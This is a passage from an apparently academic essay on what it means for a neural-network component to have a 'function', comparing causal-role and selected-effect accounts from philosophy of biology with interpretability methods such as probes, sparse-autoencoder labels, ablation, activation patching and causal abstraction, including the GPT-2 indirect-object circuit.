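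The biologist W. Ford Doolittle made a different argument in *Is junk DNA bunk?* (2013). The amount of DNA in a species has little to do with its complexity. Lungfish, for instance, have about 30 times as much DNA as humans. Doolittle asks what would happen if researchers used ENCODE's method to count functional elements in such large genomes. If they found about as many as in humans, he argues, it would be sensible to regard the rest of the lungfish's DNA as junk or as having a merely structural role.

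If they found far more, there would be three possible explanations. Lungfish might be much more complex than we are, which is hard to believe. ENCODE's definition might include many sites that biologists would not normally call functional. Or larger genomes might spread the same functions over more sites. Doolittle thinks there is a good case for each of the last two.

According to Chemistry World, critics also argued that removing a stretch of DNA and seeing a trait disappear is not the same as discovering what that DNA is for. The magazine traces the whole dispute to the lack of any agreed meaning of "function" in biology.

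The critics' standard also has limits, because comparing species can miss DNA that became useful only recently, or DNA whose length matters more than its exact sequence. ENCODE's definition was legitimate for some purposes, since someone who studies how cells work has good reason to want a list of the sites where proteins bind. But it could not show that there is no junk DNA, because "junk" is a claim about what DNA is for. It did not establish causal roles either, because a protein may bind to a site without contributing to anything the cell does.

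A survey of a neural network could make the same mistake if it counted as functional any neuron that responded reliably to some recognisable property of the input. Both hidden units in the small network would then count as functional. If we count only units that help produce the right output, only h1 does.

Doolittle's thought experiment also applies here. Suppose we add 98 hidden units that all copy x2 and give each an output weight of 0. The network's outputs don't change, but the first method now counts all 100 units as functional, while the second still counts only one. His possibility of spreading applies too. If we instead add a unit that copies x1 and shares the work equally with h1, the second count also rises, although the network can do nothing new.

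The practical harm depends on how people use the count. Someone who relies on it to make a model smaller might keep hundreds of neurons that contribute nothing. Or if a researcher finds a neuron that responds to false statements, a newspaper might report that training has given the model a part for lying. But the researcher has shown only what makes the neuron respond. The neuron might help the model correct false statements or imitate them, or it might have almost no effect.

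### Keeping both notions

Many philosophers of biology are pluralists about function. They accept both causal-role and selected-effect functions, mainly because the two notions are for answering different questions, and they ask only that people not confuse them. Godfrey-Smith takes this view, and Amundson and Lauder defend causal roles in anatomy without asking evolutionary biologists to give up selected effects.

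Davies would object that selected effects are just a kind of causal role, and Neander would object that physiologists do not use Cummins's notion of function. But even if one of them is right about biology, people will still want to know both how a network works and how it came to work that way. Pluralists need only claim that answering one of these questions does not answer the other.

Interpretability researchers need to say which kind of function they mean, because the same people analyse how circuits work and speculate about why training produced them, sometimes in one paper. In biology, a reader can often tell from the subject. An anatomist who describes how a muscle moves a jaw probably means a causal role, and a biologist who compares survival rates probably means a selected effect.

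Williams and colleagues defend another kind of pluralism, about how to divide a network into parts. They think the best division may depend on whether researchers want to control a model's outputs, understand how it generalises or detect deception. This fits well with causal-role functions, which depend on the capacity someone wants to explain. It does not apply to selected-effect functions, since researchers' aims do not affect whether training strengthened a connection because of some effect.

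### What to include in a claim about function

A claim about what a component does is much easier to check if the author states the capacity, the analysis, the range of inputs and whether the claim covers the component's history. The table lists these details for h1 and for an imaginary neuron that someone might otherwise describe as "for detecting French".

| | Hidden unit h1 | Imaginary French neuron |
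|---|---|---|
| Capacity | Giving an output near 1 when only x1 is on | Predicting the next word of a French sentence |
| Analysis | h1 copies x1, and the connection with weight v1 passes the copy on | Earlier layers identify the language, and the neuron then raises the scores of French words |
| Range of inputs | The two training cases | News articles in five languages |
| History | Training strengthened the connection but did not create h1 | None claimed |

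A case from neuroscience shows that naming the capacity is not enough to identify a component's function. Researchers marked cells in a mouse's dentate gyrus, part of the hippocampus, that were active while the mouse explored a harmless place. They later reactivated the cells while giving the mouse shocks somewhere else. When the mouse returned to the harmless place, it froze in fear, and the researchers concluded that the cells stored its memory of that place. Mace counts at least six functions that fit the result. For instance, the cells might hold only an index to a memory stored in the cortex, rather than the memory itself. All six concern how the mouse remembers, so only an analysis of remembering can distinguish them. Another group narrowed the options by silencing the region at different stages and found that mice needed it to acquire the memory.

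The range of inputs matters because a component may do something else on inputs that nobody tried. One neuron in Llama pushes the model towards the word "John" whether the text is about a password cracker or a Gospel writer. A researcher who tested it only on articles about computer security might conclude that it helps the model name hacking tools. Olah and colleagues admit that even their seven arguments can't rule out some rare input to which the curve detectors respond for another reason.

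Most claims about a component's function don't need to include its history. For example, to predict what will happen if we remove a neuron, we need to know only what it does now. An author who does want to include history should say what kind, because each kind needs different evidence. They might mean that training strengthened the component because of its effect, that a designer intended the effect, or that people copied this version of the model because of the effect.

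## Evidence from watching a trained network

The easiest evidence to collect about a component is a record of its activations on ordinary inputs. Researchers can collect it without changing the network or having a theory of how it works. Most claims that a neuron "detects" something start from these records.

Unit h2 in the small network is a useful test of such methods. It copies x2 perfectly, so any method that uses only its activations should give it a perfect score, even though the output hardly depends on h2.

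### The inputs that excite a component most

To find a component's top-activating examples, a researcher runs a large collection of texts or images through the network, records the component's activation on each, and looks at the ten or twenty with the highest activations. The researcher takes any feature these examples share as a description of the component. All of h2's top examples have x2 on.

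The examples that activate a neuron most strongly may be unlike the rest of the examples that activate it. A neuron might reach 10 on legal French, which makes up one token in 10,000, and 2 on ordinary commas, which make up one token in 100. The top twenty examples will then all be legal French. But over 10,000 tokens, the neuron's activations add up to 200 on commas and 10 on legal French, so a researcher who reads only the top twenty misses about 95 percent of the neuron's activity.

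The list also depends on the collection, since it can't include legal French if the collection has none. In 2021 Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues showed that top-activating examples can mislead. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) cites their work as evidence of illusions about single neurons, which are explanations that look valid but don't reflect what the network computes.

### Selectivity and importance

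A researcher can avoid relying on a few extreme examples by averaging over many inputs. Selectivity measures how strongly a unit prefers one class of input to the others. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, define it as

(highest class average − average over the other classes) ÷ (highest class average + average over the other classes).

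If a unit's average activation is 0.9 on pictures of cats and 0.1 on everything else, its selectivity is (0.9 − 0.1) ÷ (0.9 + 0.1), or 0.8. A unit that responds equally to all classes scores 0, and one that responds to only one class scores 1. If each of the two training cases is treated as a class, h1 and h2 both score 1.

Morcos and colleagues tested whether selective units matter more to a network. In three image classifiers, they measured the selectivity of each unit. They then ablated the units one at a time, by holding each unit's activation at zero, and recorded how much the error on new images changed. In the two larger networks, a "unit" was a set of neurons that respond to the same pattern in different parts of the image.

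In a network that reads handwritten digits, the correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage from removing it was only 0.095, and removing many highly selective units made little difference. In a network that sorts small photographs into ten categories, the correlation was −0.428, so more selective units tended to matter less. Most of that negative correlation came from the early layers, and the later layers showed no relationship. There was also no sign in the third and largest network that selective units mattered more.

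Morcos and colleagues measured selectivity for whole classes, such as cats, and warn that selectivity for simpler features might behave differently. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) describes a study in which removing the units most selective for orientation did more damage than removing less selective ones. Removing units one at a time can also hide their importance. If ten units carry the same information, the network may work without any one of them but fail without all ten. When another research group removed several units together, selectivity appeared to help.

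Hu and colleagues report that Dipani and Ratan Murty again found in 2026 that a unit's selectivity poorly predicts its importance. They also report that David Bau's group had found units with a recognisable meaning that affected a network's behaviour when researchers manipulated them. So some selective units matter and others don't, and we can't tell which from their selectivity. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) reports that networks can also do well without learning selective units, but *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) finds that selectivity matters for learning in the earliest stage of training.

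A search for selective units can also miss information that many neurons carry together. Hu and colleagues cite recordings from the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, in which researchers could still decode details of an animal's task after leaving out every neuron that was selective by itself.

### Reading information out with a probe

A probe is a small classifier that reads a chosen property from many activations at once. To build one, a researcher:

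1. collects inputs and marks each with the property, such as whether a film review is favourable;
2. runs them through the network and records the activations at one layer;
3. trains the probe, often just a weighted sum of those activations, to give the right answer on most of the inputs, while leaving the network's own weights alone; and
4. tests the probe on the remaining inputs.

A probe on the small network could give h1 a weight of 0 and h2 a weight of 1, and it would always predict correctly whether x2 was on. The probe would have learned to use information that the network does not use.

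The same thing happens in language models. Hu and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Abhilasha Ravichander and colleagues, which found that models encode linguistic properties even when their training task doesn't require them. In the same year, Yanai Elazar and colleagues found that a probe's accuracy does not reliably indicate how much the probed information matters to the model's behaviour. Similarly, neuroscientists can decode an object's category from activity across much of the human visual system, but only some of that activity predicts how people categorise the object.

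Even if a network uses the information, training may not have put it there. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its title from a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Standard analysis found spots in the fish's brain that seemed to respond, because the researchers had tested many spots without correcting for the number of tests. The paper proposes a similar check for neural networks, applying the same interpretability method to copies of the network with random weights.

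The paper first tries this with probes for whether a film review is favourable, using 1,000 sentences, the language model BERT and 100 copies of BERT with random weights. The test counts the random copies on which a probe does at least as well as on the trained model. If there are none, the p-value is 1/101, or about 0.01. Probes did better than guessing on every layer of the trained model, but no layer was statistically distinguishable from the random copies. The later layers did show an upward trend.

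When the probes predict parts of speech instead, only the middle layers outperform the random copies. Much of the information about parts of speech is already available in the embedding, the fixed list of numbers a language model first gives each token, and random layers pass it on. The other layers can therefore contain this information without outperforming the random copies.

A third test used probes to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names. Here the random copies kept the trained embeddings. A probe on the embeddings alone explained about 45 percent of the variation in location. This fell to about 38 percent after the last random layer, while probes on the last layers of the trained model did clearly better than those on the random ones. Training therefore made location easier to read, but the test does not show whether the model uses it.

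### Labels written by language models

Researchers can't read top-activating examples for every component of a large model, so they often have another language model do it. The labelling model receives passages that activated the component, usually with the relevant tokens marked, and writes a short description. Researchers then check how well the description predicts the component's activations.

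One way to check a component's description is to have a language model estimate the activation on each token from the description alone, then correlate the estimates with the real activations. Another method, called fuzzing, takes less compute. It marks tokens in a set of passages, and the component was active on the marked tokens in only some of them. Given only the description and the marked passages, a language model judges which markings are correct. The score is the chance that it rates a correct marking above an incorrect one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect judgement gives 1.

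Much of this work concerns features found by a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to re-describe a model's activations as combinations of a few features from a large dictionary. Labels for these features now score well at predicting activations. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) report an average score of 0.90 with fully trained autoencoders. But when they kept part of the autoencoder at, or close to, its random starting values and trained only the rest, the score was still 0.87. A label can therefore predict activations well even when the autoencoder has learned little about which features to look for. This also raises the question of whether these features are real units of the model.

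A label can score well even when it doesn't seem to fit its feature's examples. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025), one feature has the label "Polite expressions of gratitude" and a score of 0.946, but all five of its printed examples contain the letters "cou", as in "couple" and the French "découvrir". Either the label came from other passages, or it is wrong despite its high score. Another label, which scores 0.917, refers to body parts and objects held in the hand, although three of its five examples come from the phrase "on the other hand".

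Labels can also miss an obvious pattern. All five examples for a feature near the end of a trained model are about Procter & Gamble, but the label describes short fragments of words and scores only 0.713. A low score may therefore be due to a poor label rather than a feature with no clear meaning.

A good labelling model would describe h2 as "active when x2 is on", and this label would earn a perfect score. The score measures how well someone can predict when a component is active, and is calculated without using the rest of the network.

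### Features in networks with random weights

Heap and colleagues asked whether label scores could even distinguish a trained model from one that had learned nothing. They used Pythia, a family of transformers, the type of network behind most language models, with between 70 million and 6.9 billion weights. They compared several versions of each model:

- the ordinary trained model;
- a version with every weight replaced by a random number, keeping the mean and variance of each set of weights;
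- a version with random weights except in the parts that turn tokens into numbers and back;
- the model as it was before training began; and
- a control, in which the trained model received fresh random noise in place of each token's embedding.

They trained sparse autoencoders on the activations of each version, picked 100 features at random from each autoencoder, and had a version of the language model Llama 3.1 label the features and run the fuzzing test. The trained and random models' scores were much closer to each other than to the control's.

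The paper plots the overall scores without giving the numbers, but it lists the scores of 16 randomly chosen features for each version of the largest model. The table averages these scores for four of the versions. The last column averages a measure of how widely a feature's activity spreads over different tokens, which is 0 if the feature responds to only one token.

| Version of the model | Label score | Spread over tokens |
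|---|---|---|
| Trained | 0.85 | 0.33 |
| All weights random | 0.87 | 0.09 |
| Random except for the embeddings and output table | 0.87 | 0.12 |
| Control with noise as input | 0.49 | 0.54 |

These samples are small, but the last column suggests why random networks do so well. Their features mostly respond to single tokens. One responds only to the word "vegetables" and scores 0.960, and another responds only to the ampersand and scores 1.000. Such features are easy to describe, and an untrained network can have them because each token always enters with the same list of numbers (its embedding) and random weights still leave different tokens distinguishable. In the control, where tokens have no consistent embedding, the labels do no better than guessing.

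In later layers, the trained model's features become less tied to single tokens and harder to label. In the last two layers sampled, the four printed features of the trained model have an average label score of 0.71, compared with 0.87 and 0.94 for the two random versions. Using the label score to decide which network had learned something would therefore give the wrong answer.

Defenders of sparse autoencoders replied that the score is at fault. In a forum discussion called *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, one commenter argues that single-token features are the easiest to label and probably explain the similar scores. The discussion also quotes Anthropic's 2023 comparison using a one-layer model. With random weights, the model yielded many single-token features, but Anthropic could not find sensible interpretations for the others. Anthropic concluded that training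 creates richer structure than the text alone provides.

Heap and colleagues' own data support this reply. In random models, labels get worse as features respond to a wider range of tokens. The trained models also have features that respond to many different tokens and still score highly, such as one that responds to house numbers in European addresses and scores 0.957. The replies do not refute Heap and colleagues' claim that a high average score is not enough to show that the features come from learned computation. That claim allows that sparse autoencoders may learn something from trained models.

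On the selected-effect account, the "vegetables" feature has no function in the random transformer. Nothing adjusted that network's weights according to their effects, so no past effect of the feature explains why it is there. The autoencoder was trained, and its entry for "vegetables" may be there because it helped to reconstruct the activations, but that function would belong to the autoencoder and not to the transformer. In the version that keeps the trained embeddings, only the embeddings, of the transformer's parts, could have selected-effect functions, because the layers above them are random.

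The feature has no causal-role function in predicting text either, because the random transformer predicts text very badly and so has no such capacity to explain. It could still have a causal-role function relative to a different capacity, because someone who recorded its activations could use them to find every mention of vegetables in a document.

### From responses to functions

Recording a component's activity is usually enough to establish only the first of Cummins's two conditions, because it shows what the component can do but not whether that ability helps explain a capacity of the whole network. In the small network, we can check this by looking at the output weights. In a large model, a neuron's activation may affect many later components, and tracing its contribution usually requires intervening on the model.

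Recordings are more useful for ruling out causal roles than for establishing them. If h2 had been 0.5 on every input, the rest of the network could not have used it to detect whether x2 was on. Similarly, if a neuron is equally active on French and English text, the model can't distinguish the two languages from that neuron alone. A failed probe is weaker evidence, because the information may be present in a form too complicated for that probe to decode.

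On the selected-effect account, a component's function depends on its history. Recordings of the finished network can't establish that history, because a network that had the same weights by chance would produce the same recordings. Comparing the trained network with copies that have random weights gives some evidence. If a feature appears in the trained network but never in the random copies, training probably produced it. But training may have produced it as a by-product, without favouring it for anything it does.

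The comparison can also mislead in the other direction. Before training, h1 already copies x1 as well as it does afterwards, so a probe for x1 would find no difference between the trained network and one with random output weights. A researcher could correctly conclude that h1's response to x1 is an accident of the network's design. But it would be a mistake to infer that h1 does nothing useful, or that its response played no part in training. Training strengthened the connection from h1 because of that response.

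## Evidence from intervening on a trained network

Researchers test whether the rest of a network uses the information a component carries by changing the component's activation while the network is running and observing the output. In the small network, switching off h1 when only x1 is on lowers the output from about 1 to 0, whereas switching off h2 changes almost nothing.

### Removing and replacing activations

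The simplest way to ablate a component is to set its activation to zero, as Morcos and colleagues did, but zero is an arbitrary value. If a neuron's activation usually stays near 5, later parts of the network may depend on that level, so setting it to zero disrupts them in addition to removing information. Mean ablation instead sets the activation to its average over a collection of inputs, which removes the variation between inputs but preserves the average level.

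The choice between zero and mean ablation can change the result. Suppose v1 is 1 and v2 is 0. Setting h1 to zero makes the output wrong when only x1 is on and has no effect when only x2 is on. The average of h1 over the two cases is 0.5, so mean ablation makes the output 0.5, which is wrong, in both cases. An average can also be a value that never occurs. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) gives the example of two neurons whose joint activations always lie on a circle, so their average is at the centre, where no activations lie.

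Activation patching avoids this by taking the replacement from another real input. Mueller illustrates it with a model that has to choose between "is" and "are":

1. Run the model on "The managers" and save the activation of one component.
2. Run it on "The manager" and record how much it prefers "is" to "are".
3. Run it on "The manager" again, but with the saved activation in place of the component's own.
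4. Measure how far the preference has moved towards "are".

The two inputs differ only in number, so a large shift suggests that the component carries information about number and that the model uses that information.

Both methods need a measure of the output, so the researcher has to choose a capacity to explain, as Cummins's definition requires. A large effect shows that this capacity depends on something the component does. It does not identify what the component does (F in the definition) or provide the analysis A that explains the capacity by citing F. A good choice of patch can narrow down F, but the researcher still has to propose A.

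### Matching a network to an algorithm

In causal abstraction, the researcher first proposes a simple algorithm, matches each of its variables to an internal state of the network, and then checks whether changing a variable has the same effect as changing the matching state. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues show in *Causal Abstraction* (2025) that ablation, patching and circuit analysis can all be described as special cases of this method.

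*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) gives the example of a task in which a child or a network sees two pairs of objects and has to say whether both pairs match or both are mismatched. The answer should be "yes" for two diamonds and two smiling faces, and also for a diamond with a square and a smile with a frown, because neither of those pairs matches. One possible algorithm uses a variable B1 for whether the first pair matches and B2 for whether the second does, and answers "yes" if B1 and B2 are equal.

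To test the match, we run the algorithm on the two diamonds and two smiles, so that B1 and B2 are both 1. We then replace B1 with its value from the mismatched input, which is 0. The algorithm outputs "yes" for each original input but "no" after the swap. Next we make the same swap in the network, copying only the activations that we matched to B1. If the network also switches to "no", this swap supports the match. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps on which the network and the algorithm agree, so a perfect score is 1.

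In a network that Geiger, Harding and Icard built by hand, B1 corresponds to two hidden units whose values are equal exactly when the first pair matches. In a trained network, an earlier study could not match the variables to sets of neurons, but it succeeded after rotating a layer's activations, which amounts to matching the variables to directions instead of single neurons.

This is the closest experimental counterpart to Cummins's definition. The algorithm serves as the analysis, answering correctly is the capacity G, and recording whether the first pair matches is the function F. A successful swap is evidence that the component can do F in the network and that the network's answer depends on it.

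### Finding the indirect object in GPT-2 small

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) used ablation and patching to explain how GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right answer is the indirect object, "Mary". To their knowledge, this was the largest attempt at the time to explain a natural behaviour of a language model from input to output.

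The test sentences came from 15 templates, filled in with random names, places and objects. Across 100,000 sentences, the model scored the right name above the wrong one 99.3 percent of the time. The average gap between the two scores was 3.56, and a gap of that size makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one.

A simple algorithm can do the task by finding all the names so far, discarding any that occurs twice and outputting the one that remains. To see whether the model does something similar, Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output through the model's 144 attention heads. They used path patching, which replaces only what one component passes directly to another. The replacement activations came from sentences with the same grammar but three unrelated names, so no name was the right answer.

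They found a circuit of 26 heads in seven classes. The table describes what each class does in the example sentence.

| Class of head | Number | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token heads | 2 | Copy information about the first "John" to the next word, "went" |
| Duplicate token heads | 3 | Signal, at the second "John", that the name has occurred before and where |
| Induction heads | 4 | Produce a similar signal from what the previous token heads copied |
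| S-inhibition heads ("S" for subject) | 4 | Carry the signal to the last word, where it makes the name mover heads draw less on "John" |
| Name mover heads | 3 | Draw mainly on "Mary" and copy it to the output |
| Negative name mover heads | 2 | Lower the score of the name they draw on |
| Backup name mover heads | 8 | Copy the right name to the output if the name mover heads are missing |

On average, the name mover heads give 59 percent of their attention to the indirect object. Wang and colleagues also calculated what each head would output if it attended only to one name. That name was among the five highest-scoring words more than 95 percent of the time, compared with less than 20 percent for an average head.

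The negative name mover heads make it harder for the model to name the indirect object, so they have no causal-role function relative to that capacity. Wang and colleagues speculate that these heads help the model "hedge" and so avoid large errors when it is wrong. If so, the heads would have a causal-role function relative to a different capacity, keeping the error low over text in general.

### Testing the circuit

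Wang and colleagues tested the circuit in three ways. To test its faithfulness, they mean-ablated every head outside the circuit and measured how well the remaining heads performed. The gap between the two names' logits fell only from 3.56 to 3.10, so the circuit kept 87 percent of the model's performance. But a smaller circuit without the backup and negative heads did about as well, so this test could not show that the larger circuit was complete.

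To test whether the circuit was complete, Wang and colleagues removed the same heads from both the circuit and the whole model. If the circuit contains everything the model uses for the task, the two should get worse by similar amounts. They did when the removed heads were random or made up a whole class. But when the researchers searched for the most damaging sets of heads, they found some for which the circuit and the model differed by up to 3.09, almost as much as the original gap. So something outside the circuit must also contribute to the task.

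The last test, minimality, checks that the circuit has no unnecessary heads. Each head passed because removing it changed the gap by at least 1 percent of the gap's original size in at least one situation, usually with related heads already missing.

The analysis also predicts that repeating the other name should confuse the model, which is supposed to identify the subject by its repetition. When Wang and colleagues added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the last one, the model preferred the wrong name 23.4 percent of the time, up from 0.7 percent. An extra mention of John instead lowered the rate to 0.4 percent. Successful predictions like this are better evidence for the heads' roles than faithfulness alone, because they depend on how the heads are supposed to work together.

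In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) later studied sentences in which both names occur twice. The simple algorithm should fail on these sentences, since it would discard both names, yet they report that the full model still ranks the right one higher about 89 percent of the time. More surprisingly, the circuit did better than the model it came from, with a gap of 2.72 compared with the model's 2.12. When the right name occurred three times, the gap was 3.17 for the circuit and 1.23 for the model.

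The circuit had this advantage because the test's ablation had removed every path into the duplicate token heads except the one from the second "John", so the circuit could detect only John's repetition. In the full model, some of these heads respond about equally to both repeated names. When Nainani and colleagues traced new circuits for the altered sentences, they found the same 26 heads, with 10 or 20 connections added to the original 110. The heads' roles therefore seem to carry over to new sentences, but "discard any repeated name" does not accurately describe what they do together.

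Researchers still use the task as a test case. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) uses it partly because GPT-2 small gets some prompts right and others wrong, and because a single word determines whether it gets a prompt right.

### Parts that compensate for a missing one

When Wang and colleagues removed all the name mover heads at once, the gap between the two names' logits shrank by only 5 percent, because the backup heads took over the copying. Wang and colleagues had expected the circuit to fail.

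*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) reports similar compensation in a language model with 7 billion weights. The researchers used 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played, and replaced the output of one attention layer at a time. A later attention layer often then contributed more to the right answer. Some later MLP layers, which normally lower the score of the leading answer, also lowered it less. In the middle layers, these changes together restored about 70 percent of the lost score.

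Suppose a head adds 10 to a word's score and a later layer responds by subtracting 7, for a net gain of 3. If we remove the head, the later layer no longer subtracts 7, so the score falls by 3 instead of 10. An ablation that measures only the final score would understate the head's importance.

In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) removed individual heads while several models read ordinary text. Compensation was common but incomplete, and it varied widely from one token to the next. Sometimes it was so strong that the model did better without the head. They also found that the backup heads in GPT-2 small copy names on other kinds of text even with no heads removed. "Backup" therefore describes what these heads do in one task rather than a separate kind of head.

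The name mover heads still have a function even though the backup heads can compensate for their loss. For Cummins, a function depends on how the system actually exercises its capacity, and in the intact model the name mover heads copy the name. The backup heads have the same function relative to a different capacity, doing the task when the name mover heads are missing. A 5 percent loss therefore does not show that the name mover heads do very little.

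Ablation can also make a component look more important than it is. Hu and colleagues describe experiments on zebra finches in which suddenly silencing a brain region involved in song immediately disrupted the birds' singing, while permanent damage to the region disrupted it only temporarily. According to Hu and colleagues, the results differ because sudden silencing also disturbs the circuits that receive signals from the region. Someone who had seen only the silencing experiment might have concluded that the birds could not sing without the region.

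Most ablations silence part of a network suddenly, giving the weights no chance to adjust. Later layers then receive a combination of activations that may never have occurred in training. Rushing and Nanda warn that models can behave erratically in such states. Some of the damage may therefore come from the unusual activations rather than from the loss of the component itself.

Hu and colleagues' remedy is to state what operation a component performs, then work out what an intervention should change and what it should leave the same. Wang and colleagues did this for the signal that reaches the S-inhibition heads, which could carry either the repeated name or the position where that name first occurred. When they replaced the signal with one from sentences with a different position, the gap between the names fell at least 88 percent as much as when they patched the S-inhibition heads themselves.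 Replacing it with one from sentences that had a different name in the same position had less than 8 percent of that effect. The signal here mostly carries position, which ablation alone would not have revealed.

### Causes that are each enough

Most interventions test what would have happened without a component. Mueller points out that this test misses causes that are each sufficient alone. If Suzy and Billy throw rocks that hit a bottle at the same moment, the bottle would have broken without Suzy's rock and also without Billy's, so neither rock seems to have made a difference when considered individually.

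We can build redundancy into the small network by adding a unit h3 that also copies x1, giving h1 and h3 output weights of 1, and capping the output at 1. When only x1 is on, the output is 1. Removing either h1 or h3 leaves the output at 1, but removing both reduces it to 0. A researcher who tested one unit at a time would conclude that neither helps to produce the output.

The backup heads are a slightly different case, because the name mover heads normally act first, as if Suzy's rock had arrived early and left Billy's with nothing to break. Removing the name mover heads reveals the backups, so this kind of redundancy is easier to find than the simultaneous kind. Mueller acknowledged in 2024 that nobody had yet demonstrated simultaneous redundancy in a large language model, where similar contributions usually add up and so remain visible. But removing one component at a time can still mislead.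 Wang and colleagues could remove any one MLP layer except the first from GPT-2 small and the model still did the task well, but it could not do the task when they removed all the layers after the first together.

Neuroscientists face the same problem. Hu and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers silenced a region of the mouse brain that prepares movements. When they silenced it in one half of the brain, its activity soon recovered, but when they silenced both halves, it did not recover in time. This suggested that either half could maintain the preparation and restore the other.

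Testing every combination of components is impossible in a large network, so Mueller also recommends switching components on when they would normally be off. In the altered small network, turning on h1 when only x2 is on raises the output from 0 to 1, which shows that h1 can affect the output even though removing it had no effect.

Chains of causes raise a different problem. Suppose a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The boulder caused the ducking, and the ducking saved the hiker, but the hiker would also have survived without the boulder. Similarly, one component may affect a second, which affects the output, even though removing the first leaves the output the same. A circuit that includes only components whose removal changes the output can therefore leave out parts that explain how its other parts work.

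Mueller found an example in Pythia 70M, a small language model that can continue a numbered list from 3 to 4. A previously identified circuit contained a feature that promotes the next number, but nothing that explained what activates this feature. Mueller looked for causes of the feature's activation instead of causes of the output, and found earlier features for particular numbers, which feed into features for lists of numbers and then into features for increasing sequences. In Cummins's terms, these earlier features have functions relative to a capacity of the next-number feature, which has a function relative to a capacity of the whole model.

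### Too many analyses that pass

The liberality objection is that Cummins's account attributes functions to too many things. Experiments might address this by ruling out most of the possible analyses, but an experiment's results can also fit many analyses that contradict one another.

This can happen even in the original small network. On the two training cases, x1 is on exactly when x2 is off. We could say that h1 records whether x1 is on or whether x2 is off, and every swap between the two cases would support both descriptions. An input with both x1 and x2 on would show that the first description is right, because h1 would then be 1.

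In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) looked for such conflicts in a network small enough to search almost exhaustively. It had two hidden layers of three neurons each and output 1 only if exactly one of its two inputs was 1. They found 85 circuits, or parts of the network that could do the whole task with everything else removed. They then tried to interpret each neuron in these circuits as a simple logical operation, such as "and" or "or". They found 45,543 interpretations that fitted the circuits' activations, an average of about 536 per circuit.

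Méloux and colleagues also started from two algorithms and looked for places where the network might implement them. One algorithm checks whether at least one input is on and whether at least one is off. The other checks whether only the first input is on and whether only the second is. They found 159 matches between these algorithms and parts of the network that passed every swap test, including perfect matches for both algorithms.

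The 85 circuits are less worrying than they look, because part of a network can be able to do a task alone even if the whole network does it another way. Cummins requires an analysis to explain how the system itself exercises the capacity. A completeness test like Wang and colleagues' might rule out many of these circuits. The 159 matches are harder to dismiss, because the swaps took place in the whole network.

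The researchers counted only logical operations in single neurons when interpreting circuits, so a broader search would have found more interpretations. As they widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect matches to algorithms rose from 8 to 3,700. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the numbers, up to about four tasks. In a larger network that distinguished pictures of the digits 0 and 1, they found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers alone. They acknowledge that these networks are far from large language models, but argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models should explain why.

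Sutter and others proved a more general result in 2025, which Geiger, Harding and Icard discuss. We can match a network to almost any algorithm for its task if we may redescribe its activations in any way that loses no information. The proof assumes, roughly, that the network does the task correctly, that it is large enough to contain the algorithm, and that each layer preserves the information it receives.

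Geiger, Harding and Icard give an example of how a redescription can do this. Suppose a circuit for the matching task has one part, D1, that records whether the first pair matches, and another, D2, that computes the final answer directly from all four objects. No part records whether the second pair matches. But if we define B2 as 1 when D1 and D2 are equal and 0 otherwise, B2 will always correctly indicate whether the second pair matches. For example, if the first pair matches and the final answer is "no", D1 is 1 and D2 is 0, so B2 is 0, which is correct because the second pair must be mismatched.

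Under this description, the circuit seems to follow the original algorithm. The difference appears when we try to change B1 without changing B2. Setting D1 to a new value is not enough, because D2 still depends on the first pair, so we also have to replace the rule that produces D2. Interventions this flexible give us reason to suspect that the researcher has put the algorithm into the circuit.

Geiger, Harding and Icard do not regard Sutter's result as a disaster, because the proof shows how to control a network through the variables of an algorithm, which they see as a mark of a good causal explanation. They doubt that we can ask for more if we want to explain only one fixed pattern of inputs and outputs. In practice, the necessary interventions may be too complicated to use, and Sutter and others had great difficulty finding them despite having proved that they exist.

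But researchers usually want to know what a network will do with new inputs. If a child uses the original algorithm for shapes and faces, we would expect the child to succeed with shapes and arrows too, as long as the child can tell whether two arrows match. An artificial redescription of the child's brain that fits only the shapes and faces gives no reason to expect this. Geiger, Harding and Icard therefore suggest allowing only descriptions that reflect how the system works, and perhaps how it learns.

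One candidate restriction for neural networks is to allow only linear descriptions, such as directions. There is some evidence that this helps. In 2025, Jing Huang and others found that variables located this way helped predict a language model's behaviour on altered versions of a task. But the restriction could exclude real mechanisms. Some small networks store information in a clearly nonlinear way, although Geiger, Harding and Icard knew of no example in a large pretrained language model.

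This reply gives experimenters a reason to prefer some analyses, much as Cummins's measures of a worthwhile analysis do, but more than one may remain. If two analyses make the same predictions about every input anyone has tried, a claim about a component's function should include only what they have in common. In Méloux and colleagues' network, for instance, we might be able to say that a neuron helps to produce the right output without saying which logical operation it performs.

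### Why interventions do not reveal selected effects

Even if interventions ruled out all but one analysis of a component, that analysis would give the component a causal-role function, not a selected-effect function. An intervention tests what the output would be if a component's activation were different. A selected effect must have helped explain why the component is there or why it has its weights. Intervening on a trained network can't show this, because a network that got the same weights by chance would give the same results under every ablation, patch and swap.

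Wang and colleagues suggested that the backup heads exist because of dropout, a training method that randomly turns off parts of a network. A network trained this way does better if other parts can take over, so training might have favoured the backup heads for that reason. If so, compensating for missing parts could be their selected-effect function.
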